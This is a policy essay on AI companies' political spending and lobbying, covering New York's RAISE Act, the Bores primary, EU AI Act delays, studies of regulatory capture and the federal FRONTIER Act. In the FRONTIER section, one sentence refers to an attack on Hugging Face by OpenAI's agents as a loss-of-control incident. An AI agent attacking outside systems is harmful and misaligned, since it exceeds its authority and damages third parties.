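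The AI industry borrowed this approach from cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported in February that AI investors were copying the method.

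### The RAISE Act

Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, the version it passed barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

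Technology companies lobbied against the bill while Governor Kathy Hochul considered it. She first proposed replacing nearly all of it with text modelled on California's SB 53, then signed it on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to a compromise. The agreed amendments dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

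The legislators did save some provisions that are stricter than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will fund it through a levy. This gives the office a steadier income than California's attorney general has for enforcing SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

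OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law. But in November 2025, while the bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president had announced that it would campaign against Bores. Its leaders may have hoped that the announcement would also influence Hochul.

### Two networks and one seat

The super PAC was Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also backs it. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles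 up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, which supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources flowed to opponents of regulation (WYSU 2026). Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be used on elections, though Sledge found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The stipulation may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's gift pays for the network's other work, more of what other donors give can go to campaigns.

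Self-interest easily explains the donations to Leading the Future, since its donors own large stakes in companies that the rules would cost money. It explains Anthropic's donations less easily, because the RAISE Act covers Anthropic too. A cynic could argue that Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer and gains when the law makes its rivals careful as well, so its donations are consistent with either self-interest or concern for safety.

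The published totals for the Bores race differ, mostly because reporters counted at different times and included different groups. A week before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, put spending against him at $7.6 million and spending for him by groups that Anthropic partly funded at more than $10 million. Sledge's later count of $21.3 million covers only the two networks, with roughly $8.2 million spent against Bores and $13.2 million for him. Stan gives more than $8.1 million against and about $15 million for, or some $23 million in total. Sledge and Stan therefore nearly agree on spending against Bores but differ by about $2 million on spending for him. Allied donors may account for the gap, since Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had separately pledged $3.5 million.

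Bores lost, although by every count of the spending his supporters outspent his attackers by millions of dollars. With 87 per cent of ballots counted, Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, had 39.1 per cent of the vote and Bores had 35 per cent, according to *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026). The two networks had spent about $200 for each vote counted by then.

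Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who wanted him as his successor, and had the support of Hochul, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and much of the West Side's political establishment. He also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could reject Bores without rejecting regulation. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) lists Israel, the appetite for younger politicians and the role of big technology companies among the issues in New York's primaries that day.

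Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, took this as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it". Calvin had an obvious reason to say so. A super PAC might also keep quiet because boasting about its money would hurt the next candidate it backed.

Many advertisements paid for with AI money hardly mention AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the AI and crypto industries routinely run advertisements unrelated to their business, and cites the race for Nadler's seat as an example. In Texas, an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in it, only a line about investing in technology to defeat China.

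Rational ignorance explains this choice of subject. Voters who don't follow AI policy won't punish a candidate over it, so the super PAC has to attack her on an issue they do follow. This makes the threat to legislators worse, because the sponsor of a popular safety bill can still lose her seat if the bill's opponents find some other weakness to advertise.

### The November results

The AI industry's candidates did badly in the general election. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to figures Stan takes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The most they spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, which came from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future and supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center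 Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Both networks had retreated from competitive races by then. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42 per cent of it on Bores, but a few days before the general election, The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) counted only $8.5 million spent on it. Contested general-election races had received just 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending. Leading the Future had $31 million in reserve in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. In October OpenAI's chief executive,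 Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centre construction. He is probably right, but the retreat would have made sense anyway. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Most voters in those elections follow their party, but in a primary every candidate belongs to the same party, so advertising can have more effect.

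These results are poor evidence that AI money is weak. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. Many Republicans would have lost that day regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests that a professional campaign thought data centres were a good subject for an attack, but it doesn't show what the $4.8 million achieved.

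The effect of super PAC spending is even harder to measure in the New York primary, because nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither side had spent anything. The attack may have lost him the seat, but it may also have made a little-known Assembly member famous and brought him donors he would never have had. Measuring the effect would require many similar candidates, some of them randomly chosen for a super PAC to attack, and no super PAC has a reason to run that experiment.

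Winning percentages, by contrast, can overstate the money's influence. In *Election results*, White examined crypto and AI spending in the primaries for 88 of the seats on November's ballot and found that it met its goal in 80 of them. But groups that want grateful legislators back candidates who are likely to win anyway, so these wins don't show that the money decided the outcomes. Measured by dollars, the share on the winning side falls to 72 per cent, which suggests that the money did worse in the expensive races.

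The ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion, because voters decided a single question in each, with no candidate or party attached. But the question was about building data centres, and a person can vote against a data centre because of the noise or the electricity bill without having a view on whether AI might escape human control.

### What campaign money buys

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that industries with billions at stake would give far more if donations bought policy. In 2000 the defence industry gave candidates and parties about $13 million, while the federal government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. They also reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations change how legislators vote. In three cases out of four, the effect was statistically insignificant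 or went the wrong way. They concluded that most donors give because they like taking part in politics, much as other people give to museums.

That describes some of the AI donors rather well. Brockman calls his political spending a service to OpenAI's mission, and Amodei had warned about the dangers of AI for years before he gave his million. But the argument has a gap, because free riding among donors would also keep the total low, even if each dollar was effective. The studies are also old. They mostly cover donations of a few thousand dollars from committees subject to legal limits, and the first super PACs appeared only in 2010.

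Donors may gain influence well before a floor vote, when congressional staff decide who gets a meeting, so looking only at votes may miss it. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal campaign group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The people who wanted to attend were all donors, but the researchers randomly varied whether the request called them local campaign donors or just local constituents. Requests that called them constituents led to a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for requests that called them donors. These percentages come from only about a dozen meetings, and getting a meeting doesn't show that a donor changed a vote. Still, the random assignment makes this much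 stronger evidence than a comparison of who gave and who won.

Spending on safe seats makes more sense if the aim is access. A legislator who was certain to win will still take a donor's call, and she will probably stay in Congress for years and gain seniority. Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast that a few allies who can stop regulation may be as useful as allies who can pass laws. A bill has to get through committees and both chambers, and can fail at any stage. This favours opponents of federal safety rules, who need only one ally in a position to block a bill. A few allies help much less with Leading the Future's other aim, a federal law to override the states, because that needs a majority.

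So far the threat to make an example of Bores doesn't seem to have frightened many people. Lasher took up AI safety while the attack was under way. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he instead campaigned against the AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won his race for the state Senate. Sledge saw general election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. Public First also spent $3.5 million supporting the run for Congress of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, so sponsoring a safety bill can now attract money as well as repel it. However, this evidence would not include a legislator who read about $8 million of attack advertisements and decided not to write a safety bill.

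### Partners who want something else

AI safety advocates have rich donors but few voters who will choose a candidate based on the risk of AI catastrophe. Groups with other concerns about AI have more voters. People who live near a proposed data centre worry about noise, water and electricity bills. Unions worry about jobs, and parents about what chatbots say to their children. These issues affect people directly, so they turn up to meetings and remember how their representative voted.

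Bores tried to bring some of these groups together. He co-sponsored a one-year moratorium on new data centres in New York, which passed the legislature less than three weeks before the primary. A super PAC called Guardrails Alliance, whose funders included the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, supported him. He still lost, though he might have finished further behind without these allies.

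But these partners can get what they want without making AI safer. If a county refuses a data centre, the company can build in the next county and train the same model there. A statewide moratorium raises costs a little more, but a developer can still go to another state. Refusals would slow the most dangerous work only if they became so common that computing power ran short, and then they would slow harmless work too.

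A company can also break up a coalition by paying one partner to leave. Suppose the hypothetical safety rule that costs five developers $1 billion can pass only with the support of neighbours who oppose data centres. If the neighbours would drop out in return for $300 million off their electricity bills, the developers save $700 million by paying them. The deal may be a fair one for the neighbours, but the safety advocates get nothing. The coalition is much more likely to hold if the neighbours would want more than $1 billion to leave, or if their demands are hard to separate from the advocates'.

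Something similar happened over child safety in California. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children who use chatbots, although Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy group, had sponsored it. The group's founder then filed a ballot initiative for the protections, and OpenAI responded with a competing initiative. In January 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint measure, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to a committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. Common Sense Media had forced a leading developer to negotiate by threatening to go to the voters, which no AI safety group had managed. But the agreement did not address catastrophic risk.

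Safety advocates can also dilute their message to win votes. One Public First advertisement praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, for her work to protect children online. This may have won the network her goodwill, and a network that needs both parties has to find Republicans to praise. But a senator who sees that advertisement learns only that voters reward her for protecting children, not whether they would reward her for making a developer test its models for loss of control.

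These alliances look most useful when a single rule serves both partners. Stronger whistleblower protection would help unions as well as the engineers who spot a dangerous model. A state could require the operator of a large data centre to report serious AI incidents as a condition of its building permit, which would give neighbours and safety advocates a reason to defend the same permit. SB 53's reserved seats for labour were a small step in this direction. A coalition that just adds a data-centre ban to a list of safety demands is easier to split, because the company can accept the ban where people vote on it and refuse the other demands.

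## The EU AI Act: early rules, later delays and the measurement of industry influence

When legislators proposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, AI companies could already afford to fight them. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If rules are easier to pass while an industry is young, the AI Act should have been easier to pass than the American bills.

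### A race between learning and lobbying

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. The policymaker in this account wants to serve the public but doesn't yet know what harm the technology does. She learns mostly by watching people use it, so she has to let the industry grow. But growth also gives the industry political power, and by the time she knows which rule she wants, the industry may be strong enough to stop her.

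The argument depends on two assumptions: that laboratory tests reveal only a little about a technology's effects on society, and that officials need votes and therefore listen to whoever can deliver them. An industry's ability to deliver votes depends on four things: how many people work in it or depend on it, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where the electoral system gives their votes weight. Market success helps with all four, but not in strict proportion.

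In a hypothetical example, a regulator needs 50 million user-years of experience with a technology before she knows what rule to write, and the industry can block any rule once it has 12 million users. If the industry starts with 1 million users and doubles every year, it has 16 million in the fifth year and can block any rule, but she has seen only 31 million user-years. She learns enough in the sixth year, which is too late. If the industry instead adds a million users a year, she doesn't learn enough until the tenth year, but the industry then has only 10 million users and still can't block her rule.

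Callander gives no formula for either speed, so this is only one way of filling in his argument. But he does predict that an early law will be easy to pass but badly informed, and that waiting will improve the information while making the law harder to pass.

He adds that early companies can use their political power against rivals as well as regulators, by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own designs. Newcomers then have a reason to copy those designs, and other approaches go unexplored. If somebody invented a safer but very different kind of AI, companies that had invested in the old kind might use safety standards to keep it off the market.

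One of Callander's two remedies is to keep market power from turning into political power by giving authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry is strong. His example is America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created only after the abuses that led to the financial crisis. But insulating an agency from the legislature may not protect it from the president. In February 2025, two months before the date of Callander's chapter, the bureau's new acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work.

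Other industries might also capture such an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many other organised groups. These groups could push a central regulator to ban useful products that compete with them, and justify the bans as safety measures.

The second remedy is to let AI companies grow but limit their political power by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most employees and the most popular products. Callander hopes that rivals in a divided industry would also reveal more of what they know as they lobby against each other. But he cites his own work with H. Li, which found that competition makes it harder for a policymaker to learn about harms from companies. Both could be true, because a company has good reason to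 expose a danger peculiar to its rival's product but little reason to mention one that all their products share.

### General-purpose models and the objections of 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal fits the prediction that early laws are badly informed. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use and had no chapter on general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, added such a chapter during the negotiations.

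Mistral, an AI developer founded by three French researchers in April 2023, soon argued that the law should cover products but not the models underlying them. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

Mistral had few employees and much less money than its American competitors, but its message was appealing because it offered Europe an alternative to American AI. It also had the support of France, Germany and Italy. Four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a law in the Council, and these three have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more ally. Mistral also had a well-connected adviser and shareholder in Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues,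 2026) gives him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. A company less than a year old could thus threaten a law that the EU had been writing for more than two years, so Callander's race can be much shorter than the growth of an industry would suggest.

The three governments lost on the main point, because the agreement of December 2023 put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if training it used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times SB 53's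 maximum for one violation.

But the Act left the details of these duties to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, took comments from companies and campaigners, and published it in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues write that the code grew weaker over successive drafts until its protections for human rights were optional. The code still has a safety chapter under which developers of the most capable models assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. So a human rights lawyer and someone worried about catastrophe could disagree about whether the drafters gave in to industry.

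Most of the leading American developers signed the code, as did Mistral. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers had a reason to sign because the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But signing doesn't guarantee that a developer is obeying the law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only official "harmonised standards" give companies a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

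### The digital omnibus

In July 2025, the month the code came out, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had been calling for simpler rules. Birhane and colleagues note that by October she was openly advocating deregulation. On 19 November the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

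The Commission wanted to tie the start of the Act's high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission declared the standards ready, with final dates in 2027 and 2028 if it never did. This would have given companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly. The adopted law uses only the final dates. The Council approved it on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

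| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| New bans that the omnibus added | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

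The rules written for frontier developers began on time, so these dates don't fit a simple story in which those developers lobbied for a delay and got one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus also gave a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces those rules. The delay helped a wider group of companies that build AI into products or use it for sensitive decisions. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks were among those that welcomed it.

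Olson's theory predicts the opposite, since a few frontier developers should find it easier to organise than thousands of banks, manufacturers and employers. Callander's four sources of power explain the result better. Most frontier developers are American and employ few European voters, whereas banks and manufacturers have workers, customers and trade associations in every member state. The American government has pressed the EU on the developers' behalf, but it has no vote in the Council.

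The missing standards may explain just as much. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, had the code of practice to follow, so they could hardly argue that they lacked guidance on how to comply.

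The delay also failed to satisfy some who wanted lighter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus gave the EU more time but made mostly cosmetic changes. If companies had controlled the process, they would probably have got more than a postponement.

### Why long phase-in periods give companies a second chance

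A law that takes effect in stages gives its opponents several chances to weaken it. Opponents of the AI Act could try before it passed, while experts were writing the code and standards, and before each set of rules began. If they had a 30 per cent chance of success in each of three independent attempts, they would have about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Supporters can use the later rounds too, and the omnibus added new bans. But public attention fades between rounds, as it does before a repeal, while companies employ lobbyists all year.

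Delay also keeps a law from gaining defenders. People rarely miss a protection they have never had, and companies that have not yet paid to comply have less reason to defend a rule. Those that have paid often want to keep it, because their rivals then have to pay as well. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to an American standard on cotton dust once they had met it. Postponing a rule just before it takes effect leaves most companies without this reason to support it, and penalises those that prepared early.

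Companies may then decide to wait next time. Suppose preparing for a rule costs €10 million, and a company caught unprepared will pay €15 million in fines and rushed work. If a postponement would spare it any expense for now, waiting is cheaper on average once the chance of a postponement exceeds one in three. Each company that waits raises that chance, because legislators don't like to start a rule that hardly anyone is ready to follow. National governments that are slow to appoint regulators also make postponement more likely, and the omnibus was partly a response to their difficulties.

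Shorter phase-in periods would leave less time for all this, but they have a drawback if Callander is right about learning. If legislators had written the AI Act in 2021, they would have regulated the wrong things, and a law that is hard to change preserves its mistakes along with its protections. Regulators could partly address this by starting cheap duties, such as reporting accidents, at once and phasing in the expensive ones. Early reports would help regulators learn and give them evidence to use when companies asked for a delay.

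### What would prove capture

Many critics of the omnibus call it regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a book on the subject, would want to see more evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
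3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss demand strong evidence of regulatory capture because scholars had been careless in diagnosing it. Stigler thought one could infer a law's true purpose from who benefited. But every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. Viscusi inferred from the textile firms' silence that the cotton dust standard protected them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also have kept the standard in place.

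Evidence of intent doesn't prove capture either. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' view in time. His letter proves only that one interested observer expected capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. An AI company's leaked lobbying plan would have the same weakness as evidence.

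Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak capture, which leaves a rule worse but still worth having, and strong capture, which makes a rule worse for the public than no rule or means it must be replaced entirely. The invented safety rule costs five developers $1 billion and benefits the public by $3.3 billion. If lobbying cuts the benefit to $2 billion, the rule still does $1 billion of net good, and reformers should try to repair it. If lobbying cuts the benefit to $800 million, the country would do better to repeal it. People who call a law captured often demand its repeal, which makes sense only in the second case.

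The standard may be too strict to be very useful. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. The closest they can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out. They also accept that requiring proof of intent will make researchers miss some real capture, but they prefer this error because they think false accusations are now far more common.

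### Three studies of influence on AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors held 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024. Most were with Americans, but four were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. The published version also reports that academic capture, such as paying for research, came up in 10 and control of information in 9.

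These numbers measure what informed outsiders believed before most of the relevant laws existed, not how much influence the companies had, and the table may have prompted some answers. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they did not agree on a public interest that policy could depart from. Most of them did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Their comments on Europe were more specific, and mentioned attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold. One expert said that industry accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings that senior Commission members held on AI in 2023. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what changed as a result.

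Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The team counted 249 instances, 79 in the articles researchers had collected and 170 in the Reuters stories. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

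The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-collected articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Mechanisms were also hard to identify. Two people read each article separately, and at first they agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but that doesn't make the final answers reliable.

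A bigger problem is that the list can count mere agreement with industry as capture. One of its mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing", so a minister who sincerely thinks that strict rules would hurt growth could count as an instance, whether or not a company persuaded her and whether or not she is right. The 249 instances are best read as a catalogue of tactics and arguments that journalists reported. Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which their numbers alone can't justify.

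The most careful measurements come from a study of one narrow channel, the public comments that American agencies often invite before they issue a rule. Critics fear that companies use their technical knowledge to overwhelm officials through these comments. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the evidence each one cited.

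In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups.

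Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are little evidence that companies capture agencies through information. But a company that can meet officials in private has less need to cite sources in its comments. The study doesn't measure whether the comments changed anything, and many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Even an agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

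None of the three studies meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, and none was designed to.

| Study | Public interest | Shift in policy | Industry as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* | Reports 14 goals without choosing among them | Mostly possible future outcomes | Experts' opinions |
| Birhane and colleagues | Names broad values such as safety and rights | Not measured | Not tested |
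| Tran and colleagues | Not defined | Not measured | Not tested |

### What would have happened without lobbying

Engstrom (2013) observes that every claim of capture depends on a counterfactual, a judgement about what regulators would otherwise have done. Counting acts of influence can't establish that counterfactual. Suppose companies lobby to delay 100 similar laws. Governments delay 90 of them, but would have delayed 70 of those anyway because the standards were late. A researcher could correctly find that lobbying preceded all 90 delays, but it would have caused only 20 of them.

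Counting also misses bills that legislators never write because they expect companies to fight them. The evidence on super PACs has the same gap. Carpenter and Moss's definition would also exclude these cases, because it requires action by the industry.

The omnibus meets parts of their test. Policy shifted, with one group of high-risk rules delayed by 16 months and the other by 12, and companies had asked for a delay. But if applying the rules without standards would have produced confusion and paperwork instead of safety, the delay served the public too. Carpenter and Moss (2013) warn in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a match between policy and an industry's wishes may mean only that the public wanted the same thing.

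Companies lobbied against both the general-purpose rules and the high-risk rules, but the EU delayed only the rules that lacked standards or a code, which suggests that readiness mattered. In the 2023 dispute, France, Germany and Italy took the same position. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so concern for a national champion can't fully explain their position.

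The standards committees are probably the best place to look next for evidence of industry influence. Their delay gave the EU its main argument for postponing the high-risk rules, and companies take part in their work. One of the experts interviewed in 2024 suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing such committees down. If the committees' records showed that the companies with most to gain from a delay had repeatedly held up drafts that others were ready to approve, the evidence of capture would be much stronger. If the drafts were late because the technical questions were hard, the omnibus would look more like an ordinary failure of planning.

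## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft: who writes the federal rules

Claims that industry influenced a law are usually hard to test because there is no version written without that influence. Federal AI policy in 2026 partly provides one. In July, six members of Congress introduced a bill to regulate frontier developers, and in October Politico published a rival text that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially on Capitol Hill. Both texts include preemption, which means the federal law would override state laws on the same subject. The comparison is imperfect because the six members also took outside advice, but it shows which clauses Anthropic chose to write differently.

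### A 269-page draft and a narrower bill

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers.

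A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper notes. Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Every group seems to have found something in the bill to oppose, even though a long bill can win support by including provisions that appeal to each of them.

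On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which was drawn from one part of the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill's preemption clause covers a few subjects instead of model development in general, but it drops the draft's three-year limit.

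The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on bigger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report critical safety incidents. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. For developers above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, a licensed outside organisation must also assess whether the framework is good enough. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators.

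FRONTIER is stronger than California's SB 53 in several ways. It directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, while SB 53 sets no minimum requirements. Its $1 million penalty applies for each day of a violation, so a month's violation could cost $30 million. Developers must also report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody is hurt, a rule that would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

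The outside assessors apply a less impressive standard. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $500 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. The bill wouldn't satisfy people who think no company should take a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster.

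### How each text would block a dangerous model

The details of Anthropic's draft come mainly from two accounts, Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm that must threaten** | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
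| **Source of the harm** | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from control |
| **Who decides** | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| **Deference to the agency** | The court may overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful | None |
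| **State law overridden** | Rules for developers on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Much the same, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| **End date for preemption** | None | None reported |
| **Can the agency raise the standard?** | Yes for frameworks and assessments, but it cannot extend the law to smaller developers | No |

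The two texts use the same damage threshold, which comes from California law, so the main disagreement is about procedure. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary can issue a provisional order as soon as he preliminarily determines that a catastrophe is imminent. He must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. He can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it if he makes a new finding on current facts.

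Courts can hear only constitutional challenges until the Secretary issues a final order. Even then, the model stays blocked unless a court decides otherwise. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks ten years in prison.

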